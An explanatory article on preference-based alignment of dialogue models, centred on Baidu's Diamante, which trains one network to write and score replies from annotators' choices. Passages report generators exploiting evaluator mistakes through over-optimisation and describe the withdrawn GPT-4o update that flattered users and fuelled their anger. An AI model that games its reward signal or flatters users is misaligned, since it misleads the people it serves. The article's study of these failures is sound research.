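# Aligning dialogue models with annotators' choices, and training the generator and evaluator together

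## Background: generators, evaluators and preferences

A dialogue model is a neural network that reads a conversation and writes the next turn. Open-domain dialogue models chat about any subject, unlike systems that book tickets or answer questions about one product. Developers usually pre-train them on a huge body of text and then fine-tune them, which means training them further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Aligning such a model means training it to reply the way people want, which requires some record of what they want. People produce one such record, with almost no extra work, when they write conversations with the model's help. The model proposes a few replies, and the writer shows a preference by taking one, editing one or discarding them all.

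*Towards Boosting the Open-Domain Chatbot with Human Feedback* (Lu, Bao and colleagues at Baidu, 2023) builds on this observation with Diamante, a method for Chinese casual chat. Diamante trains one network as both a generator and an evaluator. A generator is a model, or part of a model, that writes replies, and an evaluator is one that gives each reply a score meant to predict how much people will like it.

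### How a generator produces a reply

A generator works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PLATO-XL, the 11-billion-parameter Baidu model that Diamante starts from, has a Chinese vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. From the context $c$, meaning the conversation so far, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it, and the network computes the next set of probabilities, until the reply ends. The probability of a whole reply $r$ of $T$ tokens is the product of the probabilities along the way:

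$$p(r \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$$

The choice of decoding procedure matters a good deal. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes the common procedures. Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial replies, extends each with every possible token and retains the most probable results, so it comes closer than greedy search to finding the most probable reply overall. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities. Top-k sampling limits the draw to the k most probable tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how likely less probable tokens are to be drawn. Because sampling is random, running it several times on the same context yields different replies, or candidates.

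Training adjusts the network's parameters so that the replies in the training data become more probable. The quantity that training reduces is the generation loss, the negative log-likelihood of the target reply:

$$L_{\text{gen}} = -\log p(r \mid c) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$$

If a three-token reply has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, its probability is 0.04 and its loss is 3.22. Raising the middle probability to 0.4 through training doubles the reply's probability and lowers the loss to 2.53. In *PLATO-XL*, Bao, He and colleagues (2021) applied this loss to 1.2 billion pairs of context and reply from Chinese social media. Fine-tuning on human replies uses the same formula with different data, and in Diamante the target is the reply that the annotator selected or amended. Only the target reply appears in the formula, so the generation loss does not use any other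 candidates the annotator rejected.

### Why the most probable reply need not be the preferred one

A model that predicts human conversation well ought to give high probability to human-like replies, and comparisons across models support this. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) compared many trial versions of Google's chatbot Meena and found that people rated the versions that better predicted held-out conversations as more sensible and specific ($R^2 = 0.93$).

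This relation is much less reliable among the replies of a single model. Adiwardana and colleagues asked Meena, "Why do you like the ocean?" The top result of beam search was "Why don't you like the ocean?", and most of the other top results were variations on not liking the ocean but loving it. Sampling produced, among others, a reply about snorkelling, a move to Hawaii and a degree in marine biology. They also tried drawing several samples and returning the most probable. With 20 samples, this raised the combined mark by about 10 percentage points over a single sample, but replies chosen from 400 samples made less sense than those chosen from 20.

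In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues had 146 crowdworkers rate text of widely varying probability. Ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell, and the text beyond that point was often extremely repetitive. Text beyond that point made up less than 0.5% of the model's probability, so ordinary sampling almost never produces it, whereas a search for the most probable text leads directly to it. The effect also appears in recent data. In ratings analysed in *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026), beam search averaged 2.00 on a five-point scale, against 3.26 for human text. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) offers an explanation. Good text tends to carry about as much information as the model's output does on average, and the most probable string carries far less.

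Dull replies have an advantage because they suit almost any context. Adiwardana and colleagues built a trivial bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters judged 70% of its replies sensible and none specific. They judged 62% of replies sensible for DialoGPT, a real dialogue model of the time.

Most of this evidence concerns the extremes of probability, so it doesn't prove that probability is useless for choosing among ordinary samples. But in Lu and colleagues' own data, generation probability ranked the annotator's reply among the model's candidates little better than chance. They tentatively suggest two causes for unengaging replies. The first is that developers pre-train on public comment threads as a stand-in for conversation, but a group discussion in public differs from two people messaging in private. In an example that Lu and colleagues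 selected, PLATO-XL talks to itself. The opening line asks about its favourite food, the reply is "Are you going to treat me?", and within a few turns the subject is poison. That exchange would pass as banter under a social media post. The second cause is the likelihood objective. The most probable reply reflects what is common across all the training data, including biased or unsafe statements, and the objective doesn't account for whether anyone liked the reply.

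The two causes need different remedies. Fine-tuning on real conversations addresses the data but doesn't change the objective, so a generator fine-tuned on good conversations still favours whatever is common in them. Developers add an evaluator to address the objective.

### The evaluator and the Bradley-Terry model

An evaluator takes a context and a reply and returns a single number, the preference score $s(c, r)$. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs this score instead of token probabilities. The training data consist of preference pairs, each containing two replies to the same context with one marked as preferred. The difficulty is that these pairs don't include the correct score for either reply.

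The usual bridge from pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and suits problems such as ranking sports teams from the results of their matches. It gives the probability that people prefer reply $a$ to reply $b$ as the sigmoid of the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \succ b \mid c) = \sigma\big(s(c,a) - s(c,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose $a$ scores 1.5 and $b$ scores 0.7. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that people will choose $a$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.8}) \approx 1/1.449 \approx 0.69$, or about 69% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%.

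The loss follows by maximum likelihood, a derivation that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. Training should find the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. If the annotator preferred $r^+$ to $r^-$, the model gave that choice a probability of $\sigma(s(c,r^+) - s(c,r^-))$. For many pairs these probabilities multiply. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the thing to maximise into a thing to minimise. For a single pair, this leaves the preference loss:

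$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(c, r^+) - s(c, r^-)\big)$$

In the example, the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37, if the annotator chose $a$, and $-\log 0.31$, or 1.17, if the annotator chose $b$. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference determines how strongly training corrects the scores. Its magnitude is the probability the model gave to the choice the annotator did not make, which is 0.31 if the annotator chose $a$ and 0.69 if the annotator chose $b$. Surprising choices therefore move the scores most, and choices the evaluator confidently predicted hardly move them.

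The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result. The constant can differ between contexts, as long as both replies in each pair share a context. A score of 1.5 therefore has no meaning by itself, and comparing the scores of replies to different questions can mislead.

According to Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the model also assumes that every reply has a fixed true value, that each annotator perceives this value with a personal bias, and that the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve. The model also implies that preferences are transitive, so people who mostly prefer $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$ will mostly prefer $a$ to $c$. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that real preferences violate this.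 The model doesn't allow for ties, and it uses one number to represent relevance, wit, safety and every other quality of a reply.

How much this matters depends on what the evaluator is used for. Sun and colleagues argue that an evaluator that ranks replies correctly is good enough for picking the best one, even if it predicts 69% where the right figure is 60%. I think the sparseness of the data is a harder and more practical problem than the shape of the curve.

 

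Sun and colleagues counted 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models on public leaderboards that rank chatbots with the same formula. In preference data for training, each reply typically appears in only one comparison, which is not enough to estimate its score. The evaluator therefore has to generalise from features that replies share, and it may fail on replies unlike those in its training pairs.

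### Three uses of an evaluator

The simplest use of an evaluator is reranking. The generator samples several candidates, the evaluator scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Reranking doesn't change the generator's parameters, and the result can't be better than the best candidate in the sample.

An evaluator can also filter training data. It scores a large set of existing conversations, and the developer trains the generator on the high scorers with the ordinary generation loss. Google's *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) combined filtering with reranking. Its single network learned both to write replies and to predict crowdworkers' labels for safety, sensibleness, specificity and interestingness. In use, the system dropped candidate replies whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the rest by a weighted sum of the other predictions,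 with sensibleness counting three times as much as each of the others. Thoppilan and colleagues also used the predictions to cut 2.5 million turns of dialogue to 800,000, on which they fine-tuned the generator. A fixed threshold made sense because LaMDA's evaluator predicted explicit ratings. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so a developer who wants to filter with them must first make them comparable across contexts.

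In reinforcement learning the evaluator supplies the reward, and in that role its usual name is reward model. The generator writes a reply, the evaluator scores it, and an update makes high-scoring replies more probable. The generator can thus move towards replies that it would rarely have proposed before, including replies that exploit the evaluator's mistakes. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, describe the resulting failure, over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality declines. The common safeguard is to subtract a penalty that grows as the generator drifts from its starting point:

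$$\text{reward} = s(c,r) - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(r \mid c)}{p_{\text{start}}(r \mid c)}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Since the score is now weighed against this penalty, the score's scale matters as well as its ranking of replies.

Training of this kind makes preference and probability diverge further. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* that in large samples from a preference-tuned model, a higher average reward goes with a lower average log-probability under the original model.

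### The standard sequence, and what Diamante added

The best-known recipe uses these pieces in sequence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors.

1. **Fine-tuning.** The contractors wrote model answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts.
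2. **Reward model.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs, which yields between 6 and 36 preference pairs per prompt. The team trained a separate evaluator on these pairs with the preference loss.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The generator practised on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The evaluator supplied the reward, with a drift penalty of the kind above.

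The evaluator's parameters stay fixed during the last stage while the generator changes. Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can collect new comparisons and repeat the last two stages, though most of their own comparisons came from the fine-tuned models and fewer from models trained with reinforcement learning. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The contractors' judgments were noisy, as they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose comparisons were not in the training data about 70% of the time.

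LaMDA appeared in January 2022 and InstructGPT in March. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2022) released Diamante as a preprint that August, and the conference version followed at ACL in July 2023. Few of its parts were new. The preference loss was standard, and LaMDA already used one network that both wrote and scored replies. Diamante changed where the preferences come from and when training uses them. Annotators compose a conversation by selecting, revising or replacing the model's candidates, which provides both a reply to imitate and a preference over the displayed candidates without a separate round of rating. Diamante then trains on both signals in the same run by adding a preference loss to the generation loss. Thoppilan and colleagues had trained LaMDA's two abilities one after the other, which Lu and colleagues avoided because later training can erase what the model learned earlier. Diamante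 uses no reinforcement learning, and its evaluator only reranks candidates.

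## Deciding whether choices can replace ratings

Diamante's annotators chose replies rather than scoring them out of five or labelling them as rude. To judge what this loses, it helps to consider separately what information a rating contains that a choice doesn't, and how reliable each is.

### What a choice leaves out

An explicit rating is a score or label that a person gives a reply on request. The same scale applies to replies in other conversations, so ratings can be compared across them. If the rater marks several attributes separately, as LaMDA's crowdworkers did, a low mark also shows which attribute is at fault. A choice shows only that the person preferred one candidate to the others on the screen, but it requires no extra step.

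Choices record which reply an annotator prefers, but not how good it is. Suppose a user writes, "My dog died this morning," and the generator proposes seven replies. Five change the subject, one is a joke about cats, and the last is "Oh. That happens." On a five-point scale, a rater might give the last reply a 2 and the others a 1. An annotator who must pick one will pick the last, which yields six preference pairs in its favor. Six replies rated 4 and one rated 5 would also yield six pairs. The preference loss has the same form in both cases, so training favors the cold reply over the other candidates just as it would favor the reply rated 5.

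Letting annotators refuse every candidate, as Diamante does, restores some of the missing information, because a refusal suggests that none was good enough. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) let annotators mark a pair as "Neither response is valid" when both replies were too bad to compare, but left those judgments out of training.

A choice also doesn't record how much better the winner is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm using only such choices can always find the model a developer would prefer overall. In their proof, model A gives the better reply to one prompt and model B to another. One developer cares mostly about the first prompt and another mostly about the second. Both developers choose the same reply to each prompt, so their data are identical, and any algorithm must return the same model to both,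 which is the wrong model for one of them. In the paper's illustration, model A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while model B polishes two other answers, each improvement worth 0.2. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is far more valuable.

The Bradley-Terry model turns choices into numerical differences, but it doesn't avoid this problem because it estimates the size of a difference from how often people choose one reply over the other. Whitfill and Slocum point out that people would nearly always choose a reply without an obvious spelling mistake over one with it, and the same is true of dangerous medical advice. The model would therefore estimate about the same difference in both cases, even though the medical advice matters much more.

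This result matters less for reranking, which only compares candidates for a single context, than for training, which changes the parameters that produce every reply and can improve replies to some prompts while worsening others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on preference pairs without a separate evaluator. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it began. Diamante's preference loss also updates a network that writes replies, so the method makes similar trade-offs between prompts without any data on which are worth making.

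As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse reply with the better one, and collected over 25,000 such judgments. The labellers reported that each judgment took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. In one test, labellers also said which of two models they preferred overall, where the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the stated payments selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on choices. In ordinary training on the real data, the two methods favoured the preferred reply about equally often. Training on payments did better on pairs that labellers cared about (56.7% against 52.8%, weighted by payment) and worse on questions of style (55.6% against 66.7%).

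These payments are still comparisons between two replies, so a developer can use them to learn the strength of a preference without asking for ratings. However, the developer has to ask a question to learn this, so collecting the preference takes extra work.

### How far ratings and choices agree

Ratings and choices can differ in more than scale, because people may rank the same replies differently when they rate them than when they choose between them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this with replies from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Annotators rated single replies from 1 to 7 and, independently, compared pairs of the same replies, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then converted each pair of ratings into a choice, so a reply rated 5 beat one rated 4. Across 500 human comparisons, the ratings and the choices agreed only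 40.6% of the time.

Ratings and choices picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of the comparisons. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Bansal and colleagues also checked how well one person's choices matched the majority verdict of three others, counting a tie against a winner as half a match. Agreement was 62.7%, compared with 63.1% between ratings and choices under the same rule, so changing the format altered the verdict about as much as changing the annotator did. Neither figure is high, since random verdicts with the same shares of ties and wins would score about 56%. Many of the pairs were close, and the researchers found that conflicting verdicts tended to fall on the closer ones.

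Wang and colleagues found much stronger agreement. Their annotators first rated two replies on five-point scales and then chose between them, from "slightly better" to "much better", with no option for a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs. The preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. Annotators also consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness ratings were equal, so choices captured differences that those ratings missed.

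Differences between the two study designs probably explain much of the gap. Someone who has just given one reply a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second, so rating first makes the choice more likely to match the ratings. Wang and colleagues also averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair, which removes a lot of noise. Their 0.90 is best read as an upper estimate of how well the formats agree, and Bansal's 40.6% as the result for separate judgments of similar replies.

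#### Which format people use more consistently

Choices have one clear statistical advantage over ratings because a rater's strictness cancels out when the same person compares two replies. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) reports that raters differed a lot in severity but tended to agree on which dialogues were better.

Studies that directly compare the two formats mostly favour choices, though the clearest ones concern images. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where annotators judged how attractive images were, the rank correlation between annotators was 0.74 for pairwise choices and 0.62 for ratings. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found, in a study with eight participants, that choices were faster and more consistent than ratings.

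Annotators may find it harder to agree on choices in conversation. *AttuneBench* (2026) reports agreement among three annotators on emotional conversations, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.23 for choices between replies and from 0.38 to 0.51 for a yes-or-no label. The two annotators who differed most in age and background agreed least on choices. Three annotators provide only weak evidence, but emotional conversations are closer to open-domain chat than image captions are. The results suggest that people may share a sense of what is acceptable but disagree about what they like best.

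People don't always agree with themselves either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers kept only the strong preferences for testing models. A developer who collects only choices can't do that, because a choice doesn't record how strongly the annotator preferred the reply.

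#### What the format does to the trained model

Bansal and colleagues trained one evaluator on ratings and another on choices, and had each pick the best of 64 candidate replies from Alpaca. Human judges then compared the picks with replies from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. A random candidate won 33.9% of the time, the rating-trained evaluator's pick 39.2% and the choice-trained evaluator's pick 45.1%. When the judges rated replies instead of comparing them, the choice-trained evaluator's advantage disappeared. Its picks gained 4.3 points over a random candidate, while the rating-trained evaluator's picks gained 5.0.

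So a test that uses choices can overstate the quality of a model trained on choices. The experiment provides less evidence about human feedback, because both evaluators learned from GPT-3.5's judgments, one from 46,500 comparisons and the other from 24,600 ratings. There was too little human data to train them.

Wang and colleagues trained on human judgments of the same prompts and replies, which makes theirs the fairer contest. They tested evaluators built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether an evaluator scores the better of two replies higher. An evaluator trained on helpfulness ratings got 93.0. One trained on choices with the ordinary preference loss got 91.5. Multiplying each pair's loss by the stated strength of the preference, $m$, raised this to 92.7:

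$$L = -m \log \sigma\big(s(c, r^+) - s(c, r^-)\big), \qquad m \in \{1, 2, 3\}$$

Here a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Training on ratings first and then on these weighted choices did better still, at 93.7.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything in the annotation. For implicit preferences, the more relevant score is 91.5, because a pick doesn't include $m$. That score is only 1.5 points below the one for ratings, but the comparison comes from a single benchmark. The data were also less noisy than a single annotator's passing choices will be, because the team had dropped pairs on which annotators conflicted or showed no overall preference.

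### What people reward besides quality

Annotators rarely explain their choices. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that many annotation protocols deliberately leave the criteria open and rely on the reward model to infer them. The reward model then learns whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones, including features that nobody meant to reward.

Length is the best-documented example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers the evidence, including an experiment in which a language model judged replies on the principle that longer is better. Its verdicts matched 57.1% of the human choices in Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare replies from two models, and 57.7% in PRISM, another preference dataset. Random choices would match about 50%. Other data show less of an effect. In the dataset behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026),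 chosen replies averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and Bansal and colleagues found no discernible difference in length in their data.

Training can amplify a slight bias in the data. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback dramatically amplified a small skew towards length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a related problem in the evaluators. The researchers altered replies to make them longer, vaguer, more structured, more flattering or fuller of jargon, and compared reward models' preferences with people's. The mismatch exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon and was about 15% for structure. An evaluator can therefore learn to favour vague replies even when the people who supplied the choices don't.

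A preference for agreement with the user is more worrying, since it can reward false replies. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an analysis in which matching the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted human preference. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows this claim. Across three datasets, preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, as it would be if a user said that the earth is round. The evidence on confidence is thinner. *Reward Bias Substitution* names a confident tone, along with flattery, as a feature that training may favor more strongly when developers correct an evaluator for length.

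Comparing replies can distort judgments. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that showing two replies side by side amplifies unimportant differences in tone or style, and that preferences can shift depending on which other replies are shown. The study tested language models as judges, so applying its findings to people is a guess. It is a plausible one, because a writer looking at seven similar greetings has little except style to go on.

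Greetings in casual chat pose another problem. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people asked to judge generic exchanges often have no real preference and answer only because the task requires it. The paper suggests filtering out such exchanges or asking only whether the reply is acceptable, which is a very coarse rating.

Ratings can be biased too. In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators preferred the second reply in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They also gave the second reply the higher helpfulness rating more often, by 39.3% to 33.9%. Either the second replies were slightly better or order affects both choices and ratings.

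### Counting choices as votes between chatbots

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GLM-Dialog*, used choices to decide which of several chatbots was best, and also collected ratings of the same bots. GLM-Dialog is a 10-billion-parameter Chinese model that draws on web searches. Twenty annotators each chatted with six bots at once. Some of the opening lines came from the Diamante dataset. After every message, the platform showed a reply from each bot, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. The annotator picked one reply to continue from, which counted as a vote for that bot. The platform then added the chosen reply to the history given to all six bots, so they always answered the same conversation.

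The annotators made 10,000 selections, and GLM-Dialog received the most. The team argues that this procedure is cheaper than rating and reduces bias between annotators. The first claim is easy to accept because one conversation tests six bots and annotators don't fill in rating forms. The shared history and the shuffling give the second claim some support by removing some obvious sources of unfairness. But the procedure has its own bias, because annotators who have to write the next message may favour the reply that is easiest to answer, even if another is more accurate.

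GLM-Dialog won the overall vote, but ratings revealed weaknesses that the vote count did not. Separate annotators scored conversations between people and the bots on seven measures. In casual chat, GLM-Dialog led on informativeness, engagingness and how well it inspired further conversation. PLATO-2, an earlier Baidu model, scored higher for coherence and safety. GLM-Dialog also made things up nearly twice as often as PLATO-2, with a hallucination score of 0.127 against 0.068.

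Zhang and colleagues used the votes only to compare finished bots, not for training. Their evaluation supports using choices as a cheap way to find out which bot people like talking to, but it doesn't establish that an evaluator trained on the same votes would learn what people like in a bot.

### Reading preferences from users' behaviour

A released chatbot has far more users than any developer could hire as annotators, but users aren't asked to compare replies and normally see only one. What a user does next is evidence about that reply alone, so this implicit feedback resembles a rating on an undefined scale rather than a choice among candidates.

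Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, along with the users' messages. They labelled each reply good or bad based on what the user did next, such as whether the user wrote back at length or sounded pleased. They then trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation and the reply alone, and used it to rerank 20 sampled candidate replies. Five crowdworkers compared each resulting reply with BlenderBot's ordinary one, and GPT-3.5 checked the replies for bad behaviour.

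The team also tried counting all the user's later turns, or all the words in them, but could not train an effective classifier for either. Instead, they used whether the user replied at all as a simpler proxy for the length of the conversation. In the results below, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the new replies won minus the percentage they lost.

| What made a reply "good" in Pang and colleagues' data | Lead over baseline | Off-topic | Controversial | Unfriendly |
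|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline BlenderBot | – | 11.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied at all | −1.0 | 16.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Next message had at least 20 words | +12.0 | 15.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Next message had at least 5 words | +5.0 | 13.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 14.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 11.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 12.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

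Only the leads for 20-word messages and joyful messages were significant at the 5% level. Choosing the most probable of the 20 candidates gave a lead of 3.0, so the better signals added something beyond probability.

The reasons people write back help explain the side effects. People respond to insults and provocative opinions, and the classifier that predicted whether the user would reply produced the most controversial messages. Long answers can be tirades, which may be why the signal with the largest lead also raised the share of unfriendly replies. Rewarding joy halved controversial replies, but Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversy may also mean avoiding serious subjects. Questions keep people typing, and every one of these signals made the bot ask for information more often, from 32.5% of replies to as many as 60%.

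The content of users' messages can be more informative than the amount they write. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searched 148,715 multi-turn conversations with ChatGPT for messages that revealed satisfaction, such as thanks, or dissatisfaction, such as a request to revise. GPT-4 classified the messages, and its agreement with human experts was fair to good (kappa 0.50 for dissatisfaction and 0.69 for satisfaction). When a user complained about a reply, that reply became the rejected half of a preference pair. GPT-4 then summarised what the user wanted and wrote a new reply to match, which became the preferred half. In a second version of the data, the model being trained wrote both halves. The procedure yielded 20,281 pairs. A user's complaint can identify what was wrong with a reply, which a choice between replies never does on its own.

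Training on these pairs improved three small models on standard benchmarks. For instance, the length-controlled win rate of Microsoft's Phi 3 on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. User feedback doesn't account for all of that gain, because pairs that GPT-4 wrote and judged without it brought the same model to 32.5%. For Qwen 2, the GPT-4 version of the user-derived pairs did slightly worse on AlpacaEval 2 than the pairs made without user feedback (39.4% against 40.6%), although the version with Qwen's own replies did better.

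The sample also skews toward complaints. Only about 12.8% of the conversations contained any feedback, and 13,582 included a complaint while 5,447 included a sign of satisfaction. Satisfied users mostly left without saying so. Some users complained about not getting things that a developer shouldn't supply, such as explicit content, so Shi and colleagues told the model writing the preferred reply to keep it safe, though they acknowledge that this doesn't catch everything.

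#### Asking people what they want

Asking users what matters to them, instead of relying on these signals, can mislead a developer. In a study by Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, 50 people who handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and picked the email they would rather have AI help them draft. The scenarios varied in urgency, the effort of writing a reply, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. Effort had a correlation of 0.60 with how strongly people preferred help, while urgency had no correlation with it. Yet when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first.

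A rule weighted by the participants' stated priorities predicted 57.7% of their choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on the choices themselves. The choice-based weights had an advantage because they came from the same study's choices, but a model tested on held-out choices still predicted 60.5% correctly. The differences are a few percentage points, and the scenarios were imaginary.

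Lai and colleagues conclude that systems should learn from behaviour instead of surveys, but this may not apply to ratings of dialogue. Their participants misjudged the reasons behind a series of past decisions, and the study didn't test the different task of rating a reply that is on the screen. The finding is evidence against building an evaluator from people's general accounts of what they value in a reply.

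#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Users' approval can diverge widely from what is good for them. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 25 and began to withdraw three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

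A thumb is an explicit rating, so this was not a failure of implicit feedback. Choices did not catch the problem either. Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, and their thumbs, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use looked good. The warning came from a few expert testers who said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the users' results. Several changes went in at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs contributed. But the episode suggests that who gives the feedback, and when, matters more than its format. Users judging a reply to their own message, seconds after reading it, may like flattery however their feedback is collected. An annotator composing an invented conversation has less reason to want it, which is a point in favour of Diamante's source of preferences.

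### When choices are enough

Choices are enough for an evaluator that only has to order candidates for the same context, as long as annotators can reject every candidate and can see the differences that matter. Diamante's reranking fits this description fairly well. In casual chat, any reader can spot a dull or incoherent reply, and an annotator who finds that all seven candidates are bad can write a better one. Hiding which model wrote each reply and shuffling the order are easy precautions. Discarding picks between near-identical candidates is also worthwhile, since people often reverse slight preferences within days.

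Ratings are still necessary wherever a developer needs a threshold. A safety filter must reject all seven candidates if all seven are unsafe, but a ranking only shows which are safer than others. LaMDA's developers also needed a threshold to filter training conversations, and a developer needs one to find out whether a new generator is good or merely better than the last one. When reinforcement learning has to weigh one prompt against another, the developer needs at least the strength of each preference, which a labeller can supply with a little extra time.

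To detect faults that people miss or enjoy, such as invented facts and flattery, developers need to ask something more specific than whether someone likes the reply. Raters need a definition of the fault and time to check for it, but they needn't rate every reply. Wang and colleagues' best evaluator learned from ratings and then from choices, which suggests using a modest set of ratings to establish the scale and cheap choices to refine the ranking. However, their ratings covered the same replies as their choices, so the result doesn't show how small the rated set could be.

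## Collecting choices while people write a conversation

Diamante's annotators write both sides of a conversation, and PLATO-XL suggests what each speaker might say next. How useful the annotators' choices are as preference data depends especially on what the interface shows and records.

### How an annotator writes a conversation

Lu and colleagues describe three steps, the last two of which repeat.

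1. The annotator writes an opening line on any subject. For anyone short of ideas, the screen suggests topics such as e-sports streamers and Chinese pop music.
2. PLATO-XL reads the conversation so far and proposes seven candidate replies. It uses top-k sampling so that they differ in content and in where they take the conversation.
3. The annotator selects a candidate as it stands, revises one, or rewrites, which means composing a new reply because no candidate is suitable. Clicking a candidate copies it into the input box, where the annotator can edit it before submitting.

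The submitted reply joins the conversation, PLATO-XL proposes seven candidates for the next turn, and the loop runs for at least seven rounds.

In the paper's example, the annotator opens by asking what to do about a cat that sheds everywhere. After a few turns about vacuuming and British shorthairs, one speaker worries because the cat eats his own hairballs. Two of PLATO-XL's candidates say the other speaker's cat does the same, and two recommend a hairball remedy. The others ask how old the cat is, suggest cat grass, or blame a shortage of trace elements and advise seeing a vet. The annotator's reply is "You can give him some hairball remedies. It's not a big problem." This looks like a revision of one of the two remedy candidates, but we can't tell which from the final text. The reassurance may come from a third candidate, which begins "It is okay."

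### What the annotators produced

The 147 annotators wrote 6,838 conversations containing 98,115 utterances, or about 14 per conversation. They selected one of PLATO-XL's seven candidates unchanged for 18% of the utterances, revised one for 41% and rewrote the other 41% from scratch. Lu and colleagues don't explain how they counted the openings, which had no candidates. If they counted them as rewritten, openings make up 7 percentage points of the rewritten 41%.

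The conversations cover all 26 categories of Baidu's topic tagger. The most common are society (23%), entertainment (11%) and people (10%). Pets, the topic of the example, make up 1%.

A vendor recruited experienced annotators, all with at least a high school education. Lu and colleagues gave them detailed guidelines, set admission tests, answered questions in a shared online room and reviewed the work regularly. They also monitored the share of potentially unsafe candidate responses, which stayed below 1%. Data experts then read every conversation and removed any that at least one of them judged ineligible. Lu and colleagues don't report how many applicants failed the tests, how many conversations the experts removed or what the annotators earned.

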